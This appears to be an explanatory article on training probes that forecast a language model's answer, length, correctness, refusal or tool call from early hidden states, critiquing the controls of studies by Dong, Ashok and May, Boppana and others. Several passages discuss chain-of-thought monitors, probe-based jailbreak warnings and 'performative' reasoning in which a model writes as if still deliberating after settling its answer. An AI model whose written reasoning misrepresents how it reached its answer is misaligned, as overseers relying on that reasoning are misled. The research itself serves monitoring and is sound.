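# Predicting how a language model's output will end from its early hidden states

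## What it means to forecast an output from a hidden state

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To choose each token, it computes many thousands of numbers, called internal activations, which never appear in the text. Researchers have found that a small classifier can use some of these activations from early in a run to predict which answer the model will end on, whether that answer will be right, how long the output will be, and whether the model will refuse the request. These forecasts have practical uses, such as stopping a run early once its answer is predictable. If a classifier can predict a model's answer before the model starts its written reasoning, that also raises the question of what the reasoning contributes.

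### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The models in question are transformers, which turn each token of their input into a vector, or list of numbers, and pass the vectors up through a stack of layers. Every layer revises each vector using the vectors at that position and at earlier ones. A hidden state is the vector at one layer for one token position. GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, has 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so 500 tokens of text produce 14,000 hidden states. The model uses the top layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

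The output depends partly on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs from the same prompt can produce different outputs.

The prefix is the prompt plus any output generated so far. The pre-generation state is the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model has generated any output. Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer.

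A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict an outcome from hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. An outcome is any property of the finished output, such as its answer, its length or whether it is a refusal. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual metric is AUROC. For refusals, this is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen run that ended in a refusal than to a randomly chosen run that did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe whose probabilities are all far too high can still score 1.

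### One prompt from start to finish

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model will call a tool (an outside function) or reply in words. In one example, the user tells Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the playback volume.

The model first processes the prompt, and the pre-generation state is the earliest place where a forecast can draw on all of it. Then comes the first reasoning token, which gives a second place to read. Esakkiraja and colleagues took further readings between 5% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, at its last token, and at the first token after it. They trained a separate probe for each position. (The percentages exist only in hindsight, since nobody knows how long the reasoning will be until it stops. A forecaster working live has to count tokens or use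 the pre-generation state.)

For this prompt, the probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16. The model's output restates the request, then states that the one function changes the volume, that nothing available plays audio, and that the model should tell the user so. It contains no tool call. A reader could have predicted this from roughly the point where the output states that nothing plays audio. The onset is the first token at which someone reading only the text could tell the outcome. A forecast is interesting only before the onset, because after it the probe may only be detecting what the text already shows.

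### The ceiling on any forecast

Attention in these models runs from left to right, so a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. Under sampling, each later token depends on a random draw made after the model computes that state. The state can therefore carry information about how likely each result is, but not about which one the draws will produce.

Suppose a model ends on answer A in 70% of many runs from the same prefix. The outcome distribution for that prefix is the probability of each possible outcome over such runs. A probe receives the same hidden state every time, so it must make the same forecast every time. Its best forecast is A, which will be right 70% of the time in the long run, and neither a larger probe nor more training data can improve on that.

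Suppose we have a thousand prompts, half of which lead to A in 95% of reruns and half to B in 95%. A probe can be right 95% of the time just by identifying which group each prompt belongs to, without any information about how an individual run will be sampled. In general, if P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y from prefix x, the best possible accuracy is the average over prefixes of the largest P(y | x). If a probe reaches 95% accuracy on fresh sampled runs, this shows that the most likely outcome has a probability of at least 95% on average across the prefixes.

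A high AUROC does not guarantee that a probe can predict how an individual run will end. Suppose 90% of prompts lead to a refusal in 1% of runs, and the other 10% lead to one in half of runs. A probe that only separates these two groups has an AUROC of about 0.90, but it cannot tell which runs in the second group will end in a refusal.

Random sampling can also change the outcome late in a generation. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) found cases in GPT-3.5 where a single sampled token did so. When outputs are sampled, it therefore makes sense to forecast the distribution of outcomes. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict this distribution directly. It estimated the distribution at each token of a chain of thought by rerunning Llama-3.2 3B from that point, then trained a linear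 probe on the model's hidden states to match it. The probe's KL divergence, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.11, against 0.85 for always putting all the probability on the most common answer. A probe on the states of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, processing the same text, scored 0.19. So most of the predictable part was available from the text to any competent model, and a smaller part was specific to the model that wrote it. The test was generous because it covered only ten maths questions and held out token positions rather than whole questions, and neighbouring positions tend to have similar distributions.

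### When nothing is random

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, so the same model and prompt give the same output, apart from rounding differences between machines. For a given model, the output's answer, length and correctness then depend only on the prompt, and a predictor could in principle be 100% accurate before the first token is generated. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked in this setting in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They generated greedy responses, applied a rule to each one, such as counting its tokens, and trained probes to predict the result from the model's hidden states on the prompt alone.

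In principle, the pre-generation state almost certainly contains enough information to determine the output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers different prompts give different last-token states, except for a vanishingly small set of parameter values. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same state. The last state therefore identifies the prompt, and anyone who could recover the prompt could run the model on it to get the output. The paper's recovery algorithm needs the states at every position, and there is still no efficient method that starts from the last one alone. A forecast made by recovering the prompt would be perfect but useless, because it would repeat the computation it was supposed to anticipate.

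The hidden state therefore contains the information, but how easily the outcome can be read from it depends on the method used to read it. Dong and colleagues varied the size of their probes, which were neural networks with one hidden layer, and found that small ones were enough. Performance levelled off at around 8 hidden units for outcomes such as correctness, 16 for length and number of reasoning steps, and 32 for content such as the choice of answer.

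### Future Lens and the path through a state space

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked an earlier, narrower version of this question in *Future Lens*. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J-6B continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to lead to "New", and Pal and colleagues asked whether that same state also contains information about "York" and "City".

"Future Lens" tests simple linear probes and transplants. A transplant takes a hidden state from the original run and puts it into a run on an unrelated, generic prompt, such as "Tell me something about", to see whether the model then produces the original continuation, such as "New York City". The most successful version replaced the generic prompt with ten vectors trained to make the model output the later tokens. Its best accuracy on tokens beyond the next one was just over 48%, compared with 20.1% for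 a bigram baseline, which guesses each token from the one before it. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token is easiest to read at the last layer.

The result is solid within its scope of one model and at most four tokens under greedy decoding, but several features of the test make it look stronger than it is. Pal and colleagues tested only at places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The bigram table is a weak baseline because it ignores nearly all of the prefix. Accuracy was 95% where GPT-J's confidence in its next token exceeded 90%, but only 26% where that confidence was below 30%, so many of the correct forecasts probably come from places where the context nearly determined the continuation.

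Later work has extended the range of these forecasts. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) decoded information equivalent to five or more tokens of future context from small models. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies the Future Lens method to the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word, and reports that in late layers the hidden state at that choice already predicts the word. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) forecasts story events instead of tokens. In four models, hidden states predicted the type of the next event better than base rates did, and the advantage extended several events ahead, though only 5 to 12 stories were left in the sample at the longest range.

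A second line of thought came from two 2023 posts on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. In *Simulators seminar sequence 2: semiotic physics*, Kirchner and colleagues (2023) built on an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus and treated generation as a dynamical system, which moves through a space of possible states under a fixed rule. The model supplies the rule, which turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Each sampled token extends the text, which traces a path through the space. Kirchner and colleagues borrowed terms from dynamical systems, calling a sequence chaotic if small changes at the start lead to very different continuations and absorbing if it is hard to leave. In their example, OpenAI's ada model simulated coin flips, and once it had written the same digit four or five times in a row, it kept repeating that digit with a probability near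 1.

Commenters objected that the post treated single tokens as states, although one token does not determine what can come next. They also found errors in its two propositions, which Kirchner revised that February. The follow-up, *A note on semiotic physics* by metasemi, uses a better definition, in which the state is the whole text so far and every sampled token is a branch point from which other paths were possible. Neither post measured hidden states. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) applies the idea to hidden states, defining a path that starts at the pre-generation state and adds one hidden state for each token generated. It uses greedy decoding, so each prompt has only one path.

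### Readable, settled, causal

In this picture, a forecast uses one early point on a path to predict where the path will end. People draw three different conclusions from a successful forecast, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The outcome may be readable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden state. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained linear probes on the state at the first token of the chain of thought in four open reasoning models. The probes predicted whether the model would end up refusing with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. A comparison probe given only the identity of that token did little better than chance, so the choice of first token does not explain the result. The wording of the prompt could still explain it, because the comparison probe did not receive the prompt.

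The outcome may be settled, meaning that nearly all the weight of the outcome distribution lies on one result. Ri and colleagues call a prefix locked when the refusal rate over reruns is at most 5% or at least 95%. Zur and colleagues give an example in which the outcome settles at a visible point in the text. A book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model is asked what profit or loss a price of 25.75 would bring. The right answer is a 3% profit. At the 114th token of the chain of thought, the model happened to sample the word "loss", and the outcome distribution shifted from the right answer to "3% loss".

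Readable and settled come apart in both directions. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the moment just before the model's reasoning named a wrong candidate. From the state at that moment, a probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. A probe of the same design identified the eventual answer 22.1% of the time, where guessing gives 18.6%. A candidate can be highly readable, then, because its name is the next thing on the page, even though the model will go on to answer something else. (The pattern is not universal. In Qwen3-8B, on exam questions and with a different kind of probe, the final answer was the easier of the two to read, and Han and colleagues could not isolate the reason.)

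The same puzzles also illustrate the reverse case. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them, so on average the outcome distribution must have put nearly all its weight on the right answer before the reasoning began. Yet at the prompt, the probe for the final answer performed at chance, presumably because the model still had to work the answer out. An outcome can be nearly certain even if the activations do not yet encode the answer.

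Lastly, the signal that a probe picks up may be causal, so that changing it changes the output. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Their vector was the average pre-generation state before tool calls minus the average before replies without a tool call. With the vector added, the model's response in the baby Shark example begins much as before, but then reasons that the user must want the volume function, and the model sets the volume to 100. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, steering reversed the choice in 11% to 79% of held-out examples, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. Steering along this direction can therefore change the model's choice, but the vector was added both while the model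 processed the prompt and while it wrote, so the experiment does not isolate what the pre-generation state contributes without steering.

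## How a forecasting probe is built and tested

Researchers build nearly all of these probes by choosing an outcome, recording hidden states, letting the model finish its outputs, labeling the outputs, and training a classifier to predict the labels from the states. Dong and colleagues followed this procedure for six outcomes, so their study is a good example.

### From prompts to a trained probe

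The first output token must not reveal the outcome. The model computes this token from the pre-generation state, so that state always contains information about the token. Dong and colleagues give the example of a model that must answer yes or no in the language of the question. A probe could tell "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" just by detecting that the question is in French. To block such shortcuts, they told the models to write an explanation before choosing an option and discarded stories that named an animal in the first two words.

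Researchers next run the model on a large set of prompts and store the pre-generation state at every layer. The model then completes its outputs, and a rule labels each one, for example by searching for a phrase such as "the answer is D" or comparing the chosen option with an answer key. A careless rule can make a probe seem to detect something it does not. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions to reasoning problems. Keyword overlap marked 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, while stricter marking by two judge models accepted only 5.5%. Keyword overlap depends partly on features such as answer length, so a probe could predict the looser label without detecting anything about correctness.

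For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, b is a constant, and p is the forecast probability. If w · h + b is 0, the forecast is 0.5, and if it is 2, the forecast is 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to minimise a loss, which is −log p for each example where the outcome occurred and −log(1 − p) for each example where it did not. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the loss. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this formula with two common refinements. It first puts all the numbers in the hidden state on the same scale, and it adds a penalty for large weights.

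The penalty matters because hidden states contain many numbers. If a state has 4,096 numbers and there are only 1,000 training prompts, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training prompts therefore doesn't show whether the probe works on new prompts, so researchers test it on prompts they held back.

Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer and then pick the best. The best of many probes will look good partly by luck, so it makes sense to choose it on a third set of prompts, the validation set. Dong and colleagues used 60% of their data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They tried 11 probe sizes at each layer, or 352 candidates per outcome for a model with 32 layers. Their probes are small neural networks, which can find patterns that a weighted sum misses. *Internal Planning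 in Language Models* (2025) warns that large nonlinear probes can also memorise quirks of a dataset and learn a mapping that the model does not use. This is less of a worry for Dong and colleagues, since small probes were enough.

Finally, researchers can train a probe on one dataset and test it on prompts from another dataset for the same task. For example, they might train a probe to predict the number of reasoning steps for the school problems in GSM8K, then test it on the competition problems in MATH.

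### Six outcomes in eight models

Dong and colleagues group their six outcomes into structure, content and behaviour.

| Class | Outcome | What the model had to do | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Number of tokens | Follow a general instruction | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Structure | Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | GSM8K, MATH |
| Content | Which animal appears | Continue a story with a new animal | TinyStories, ROCStories |
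| Content | Which option it chooses | Explain, then pick an option | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
| Behaviour | Whether its answer is right | Analyse, then answer an exam question | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Behaviour | Whether its verdict on a claim fits the facts | Discuss a claim, then support it or express doubt | CREAK, FEVER |

(The paper's name for the fifth outcome is "answer confidence", but the label records whether the answer was right, not how sure the model was.)

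They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2. Each came in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a tuned version, also trained to follow instructions. For the four categorical outcomes, they balanced the classes so that a probe could not do well by always predicting the most common one.

When the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, the probes predicted all six outcomes better than guessing in both tuned and base models. Forecasts of length and step count clustered around the true values for the tuned models, while the correlation was positive but weaker for the base models. On a second dataset, the forecasts were less accurate, but they still correlated strongly with the true length and step count and were still better than guessing on the other four outcomes.

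Two choices in preparing the data probably inflate these scores. First, Dong and colleagues filtered examples using the finished outputs, which a live forecaster would not have. They dropped responses of more than 1,000 tokens, solutions with more than eight steps and stories with several animals, and kept only stories about the four animals each model chose most often. Second, they added examples by cutting responses off several tokens before the revealing word and storing the hidden state at the cut. If the test scores include these examples, part of the measured accuracy comes from states in the middle of an output.

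The best layer depended on the outcome. Length and step count were easiest to predict from the middle layers, and the choice of animal or option from the later ones. The two behaviour outcomes were about equally predictable from every layer after the first few. Dong and colleagues argue that simple statistical correlations cannot explain these patterns, because the signal builds up through the layers instead of already being in the input. But a model also builds up its representation of a prompt's topic and difficulty through the layers, so probes that were detecting topic and difficulty could produce the same patterns.

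They also applied the probes for choice of animal and correctness at evenly spaced points during the output. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that a model first forms an overall plan, then concentrates on the next few words, and finally returns to the plan as the context fills in. A simpler possible explanation is that states from the middle were the least similar to the probes' training data, which came from before the output and from the cuts. This would be the case if most of those cuts came shortly before the revealing word.

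Dong and colleagues then tested tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters on length and choice of animal. Within each of four model families, the probes did better on the larger models, but size did not predict probe performance across families. The researchers left out the behaviour outcomes because the larger models answered correctly so often that there were too few wrong answers for a balanced dataset.

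Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their own outcomes. In a separate run, they told a model to estimate how many tokens its answer would take, then compared the estimate with the actual length. Base models did about as well as guessing or worse, and tuned models did only slightly better. The probes were far more accurate, and the gap was similar for predicting the choice of animal. They conclude that models encode more about their coming output than they can report. But the comparison favours the probe, which trained on many labelled outputs from that model, while the model got only an instruction or a few examples. A probe could also be more accurate than the model's estimates just by learning how long the model's answers to each kind of prompt tend to be.

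### Early warnings and early exits

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used similar probes to save computation. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote an explanation and then an answer, and a linear probe at layer 18 of 32 predicted the answer from the hidden state before the model began writing. In one example, the model must decide whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone or break it down. Its explanation opens with "Osteoclasts", which fits both options, so a reader can't tell which answer is coming until the explanation mentions breaking down bone.

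If the probe is confident enough, the system returns the forecast without generating any text. Otherwise the model writes its chain of thought as usual. Ashok and May tested this on 27 classification datasets covering multiple-choice questions (reduced to two options), sentiment, topic, toxicity and fact-checking. They measured the probe's consistency, which is how often its forecast matched the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

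To decide what counts as confident enough, they drew on conformal prediction, a method for attaching an error guarantee to a classifier. In its standard form, the method gives each validation example a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label. With 999 validation examples and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. For a new prompt, the method lists every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. The list has at least a 90% probability of containing the true label, provided that the new prompt comes from the same source as the validation examples. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but the lists will be longer.

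The guarantee applies to the average over all prompts, so accuracy can be far below the guaranteed rate on prompts where the list has only one label. Suppose there are two possible labels and 1,000 prompts. For 800 of the prompts, the list contains both labels, so it always includes the correct one. A 90% guarantee still allows 100 misses, and if all of them fell among the other 200 prompts, the single-label forecasts would be right only half the time.

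Ashok and May state the theorem but set their threshold by a different rule. They find the lowest confidence level above which the probe's forecasts were right at least 90% of the time on the validation set. When the probe's confidence is below that level, they defer to the model. (The paper uses the same symbol, α, for the error rate in the theorem and the required accuracy in this rule.) The rule is sensible, but the theorem does not cover it, so accuracy on new data can fall below the 90% target. In one of their tests, consistency fell to 84%.

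On average, the system used 65% fewer forward passes than full chain of thought, where a forward pass is one run of the model to produce one token. The reduction was at least 4.7% on every dataset. Accuracy fell by at most 1.34 points on any dataset and rose by 0.46 points on average. Ashok and May attribute the rise to the probe's mismatches, which tended to occur on questions where the model's own answer was wrong, so a mismatch sometimes replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

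They also trained probes on all but one of the multiple-choice or sentiment datasets and tested them on the one left out. The average saving rose to 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. At least one of these tests was easier than it looks, because AuditorSentiment is relabelled material from Financial Phrasebank, another of the sentiment datasets.

The 65% figure comes from a comparison with full chain of thought only. Having the model answer directly, without an explanation, would take less compute. Many of the tasks are also easy to do from the text alone. For example, classifiers that only count words do well at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The 65% figure may therefore mainly show that these tasks rarely need a chain of thought.

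Ashok and May used the same method to give early warning of refusals. They gave the model two sets of questions, some unanswerable, and told it to reason aloud and then either answer or abstain. The probe made confident forecasts for 15% of the prompts in one set (KnownUnknown) and 44% in the other (SelfAware). They also used WildJailbreak, a collection of malicious and harmless requests, and told the model to refuse the malicious ones. There the probe made confident forecasts for 83% of the prompts. On all three datasets, the confident forecasts were right more than 90% of the time. The later conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on the probes reduces jailbreaking (using a prompt written to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse) by 91%.

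The WildJailbreak result is the strongest of the three, but also the easiest to explain without assuming the probe forecasts the model's behaviour. If a model mostly follows an instruction to refuse malicious requests, a probe that detects malicious requests will predict most refusals, and so would an ordinary prompt filter. The 91% would also mean little if the system blocked many harmless requests. Attackers can write new kinds of prompts, which breaks the assumption that new prompts resemble the validation set.

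Other outcomes were harder to forecast. Ashok and May tried to predict when the model would break a required format, such as JSON, a standard layout for structured data. For JSON, the probe made confident forecasts for at least 8% of prompts on two datasets, with consistency as low as 84%, and made none on a third. When predicting whether the model would be unsure of its answer, it made confident forecasts for only about 4% of prompts. Its forecasts of whether the answer would be wrong were close to guessing, though Dong and colleagues did beat guessing on that outcome.

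Ashok and May also report that longer outputs are harder to forecast. The correlation between output length and the probe's consistency was tiny, at −0.061 on a scale from −1 to 1. Output length accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in whether the forecast was right. Prompt length made almost no difference, with a correlation of −0.004.

### From a successful probe to a plan

Dong and colleagues say that a model exhibits "response planning" if a probe can predict a property of its response from the prompt's hidden states. Their results show planning by that definition. But a successful probe is much weaker evidence of planning in the everyday sense, in which the model forms a plan and then uses it to produce the output.

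In one of the researchers' examples, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the model has to choose between a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The model explains its choice and then picks populated areas. A reader can predict this answer from the question alone, because a competent model will usually get such an easy question right. A probe could likewise forecast the outcome from a prompt's topic, its difficulty or an instruction such as "answer briefly". Researchers use several controls to measure how much of a probe's success comes from such features.

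The most direct control is a text baseline, a second predictor trained on the words of the same prompts. Only the probe's margin over this baseline counts as evidence that the hidden states add information. The margin can be small. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe identified with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. Simple text features reached 95.2%, because the year mentioned in the question nearly determines the answer.

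Weak text baselines make probes look better than they are. Word counts aren't enough to answer a question in the prompt, but another language model can answer it, so the most demanding baseline is a probe on a different model's hidden states for the same text. Zur and colleagues used one when they compared Llama with Gemma. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used three mid-strength text baselines, including one based on sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model that summarise a text's meaning), to test whether probes can identify the capabilities a request calls for. On 220 prompts with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, while the baselines were right about 62% of the time. The probes had therefore picked up more than vocabulary, but they were predicting a property of the prompt, not of the output.

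The model's output probabilities provide another baseline that takes little compute. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict which families of physics questions would make a model fall back on a shortcut. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, or 0.11 above a word-based baseline. A predictor based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible outputs, reached 0.73. With only 135 families, the gap between the probe and the entropy predictor could easily be due to chance.

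Prompt length needs its own check, because long prompts often lead to different outputs from short ones and a hidden state can carry information about its position in the text. A researcher can remove the effect by predicting the outcome from prompt length alone, subtracting that prediction and training the probe on what is left. A simpler check is to test whether the probe beats a predictor that uses only the length. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses this simpler check for AI agents, which work through a task over many turns. Such baselines can be hard to beat. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, four measures of difficulty, including prompt length, predicted correctness on unfamiliar data better than every probe that used hidden states from before the answer.

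A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels should do no better than chance on held-out prompts. If it does better, there is probably a leak between the training and test data. This control cannot show that a probe is detecting more than the topic, because shuffling also destroys any link between topic and outcome. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) adds two related checks, training probes on random numbers and on the hidden states of an untrained model.

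Leaks are a particular risk when the data contains several hidden states from the same question. If some are used for training and others for testing, the probe can identify the question and reproduce its label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* prevents this by keeping all the states from a question on the same side of the split. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) holds out whole tasks, so identifying the task does not help either.

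The strictest control compares several sampled runs of one prompt. Topic, difficulty and prompt length are the same in every run, so a probe that detects only these features cannot distinguish runs with different endings. This works only after the output has begun, because the pre-generation state is also the same in every run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reads hidden states after an agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns and calculates the AUROC separately within each task. The probe may still be detecting differences in what the agent has already written, so it should be compared with a text baseline given the same prefix. For a probe on the pre-generation state, researchers can use repeated runs to estimate how likely each outcome is and check the probe's probabilities against those estimates.

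Dong and colleagues report only one of these five controls. They kept each original response and its shortened copies in the same part of the split. They used one greedy run per prompt and left repeated sampling to future work. Ashok and May took one hidden state per prompt for their main results and tested on separate prompts, which largely avoids dividing examples from the same question between the training and test sets. The February 2025 version of their paper reports no text baseline, shuffled labels or repeated runs. It reports a correlation between prompt length and consistency but doesn't test how well length alone would predict the outcome.

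Both studies tested their probes on other datasets, so quirks of a single dataset cannot explain the probes' accuracy. Topic or difficulty still could, because either can predict outcomes across datasets. Harder maths problems tend to need more steps in both GSM8K and MATH, so a probe that detects difficulty would pass the test. The two studies therefore show that many outcomes can be predicted from a prompt's hidden states, but not how much those states improve predictions over the prompt's text alone.

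A probe that passes all five controls could still be detecting information that the model never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) discusses this problem for rhyming verse, where a probe on the line break can predict the rhyme of the next line. Attention may have copied information about the previous line's last word to the line break, and the model might never use that copy when it chooses the rhyme.

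## Predicting the final answer before and during the reasoning

Several studies from 2026 tried to predict a model's final answer before or early in its written reasoning, and their results seem to conflict. Probes often predict the answer from the start on general-knowledge questions and choices about tools, but on tasks such as checking whether a digit appears an even number of times, they do no better than guessing until the reasoning is almost finished.

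### Tool calls

The "baby Shark" request comes from a larger test in which Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two open reasoning models, would call a tool. In one of their two benchmarks, When2Call, the model should call a tool in about 57% of cases and otherwise answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. They built the other benchmark from two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with simple requests that the available tools can handle and one with requests that they can't.

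At the pre-generation state, the best layer gave an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUROC then fell to a low about 5% of the way through the reasoning and climbed to nearly 1 by the end. Forecasts from the pre-generation state agreed with forecasts from the last reasoning token more than 80% of the time. This is well above the 51% (0.57² + 0.43²) expected from two unrelated predictors that each forecast a tool call for 57% of prompts. The forecast changed during the reasoning on fewer than 20% of prompts.

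Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text baseline, which is a serious gap because the prompt includes the list of tools. Some When2Call prompts have an empty list, and a predictor could get most of those right just by checking whether the list is empty. In the BFCL test, the right choice depends almost entirely on whether the tools match the request. The two kinds of request also come from separate collections, so differences in style could reveal the class. The high AUROC therefore shows that the choice can be read from the hidden state before the reasoning, but not that the hidden state adds predictive information beyond the prompt's text.

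The dip is also hard to interpret. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty, but the dip could also arise because their probes read one token at a time. A token 5% of the way through the reasoning is usually an arbitrary word in the middle of a sentence, and its hidden state may mostly help the model choose the next word. The model can still use the pre-generation state through attention, so the signal can disappear from one token without any change in the outcome distribution.

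### Attention probes on two large models

A probe that receives all the hidden states so far avoids this problem. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used such probes on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge exam, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. MMLU-Redux has 5,280 usable questions and GPQA-Diamond has 198.

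An attention probe learns which tokens to read as well as what to read from them. In its simplest form, it has a learned vector q that gives each hidden state h_i a score, q · h_i. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes the weighted average of the states:

a_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

z = Σ_i a_i h_i

A regression on z then gives a probability for each of the four options. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 3, the third gets about 91% of the weight, so the probe can pick out one informative token among many uninformative ones. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on prefixes of random length, so the same probe works at any point in the reasoning.

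On MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe predicted R1's final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the text. A linear probe that read a single token reached 31.9%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%. Boppana and colleagues argue that the linear probe did worse because the model does not store a copy of its answer at every token. The linear probe also used training settings chosen for the attention probe, which may have lowered its accuracy but are very unlikely to explain the whole 56-point gap.

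This does not contradict the tool-call result. Each of Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes read only one position, whereas in *Reasoning Theater* one linear probe per layer had to work at every position, including thousands of ordinary words.

The 88% average includes late positions, where the text may already give the answer away. To find out how early the answer is available, Boppana and colleagues compared three forecasts at each point in the reasoning:

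- The attention probe predicted the answer from the hidden states.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and judged which answer the text was leading to.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose. A value near 0 in the table means a method improved at about the same rate as the monitor.

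| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Reasoning has been called "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, then switched when the reasoning reached the difference between Python 2 and Python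 3.

The monitor is a weaker comparison than it may seem, because it was instructed not to solve the question and to return "N/A" if the reasoning showed no clear preference. It therefore estimates when the reasoning first shows a clear preference, whereas a text baseline could also use the question. A strong model that answered the MMLU question would probably match R1's answer most of the time without reading any of R1's reasoning. So the gap doesn't show that R1's hidden states contain more than a competent reader could get from the prompt. The forced answers are better evidence that much of the reasoning was unnecessary, because R1 usually gave the same answer without it.

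The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* also claims that backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's forecast shifts a lot, but the measured difference is smaller than that suggests. In the 215 of 522 MMLU responses where the probe started at 90% confidence or higher and never fell below that level, there were 0.020 such turning points per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Boppana and colleagues also tested whether turning points come just before or after a shift in the forecast, and the results varied with the model, the benchmark and the window size.

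Stopping the reasoning once a probe's confidence is high enough can save computation. For R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy, which would mean a drop of 2.7 points if the original accuracy were 90%. The saving depends on the threshold, and the abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. Like Ashok and May's savings, these are relative to full reasoning, and skipping the reasoning on MMLU might save even more.

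### One question about a car wash

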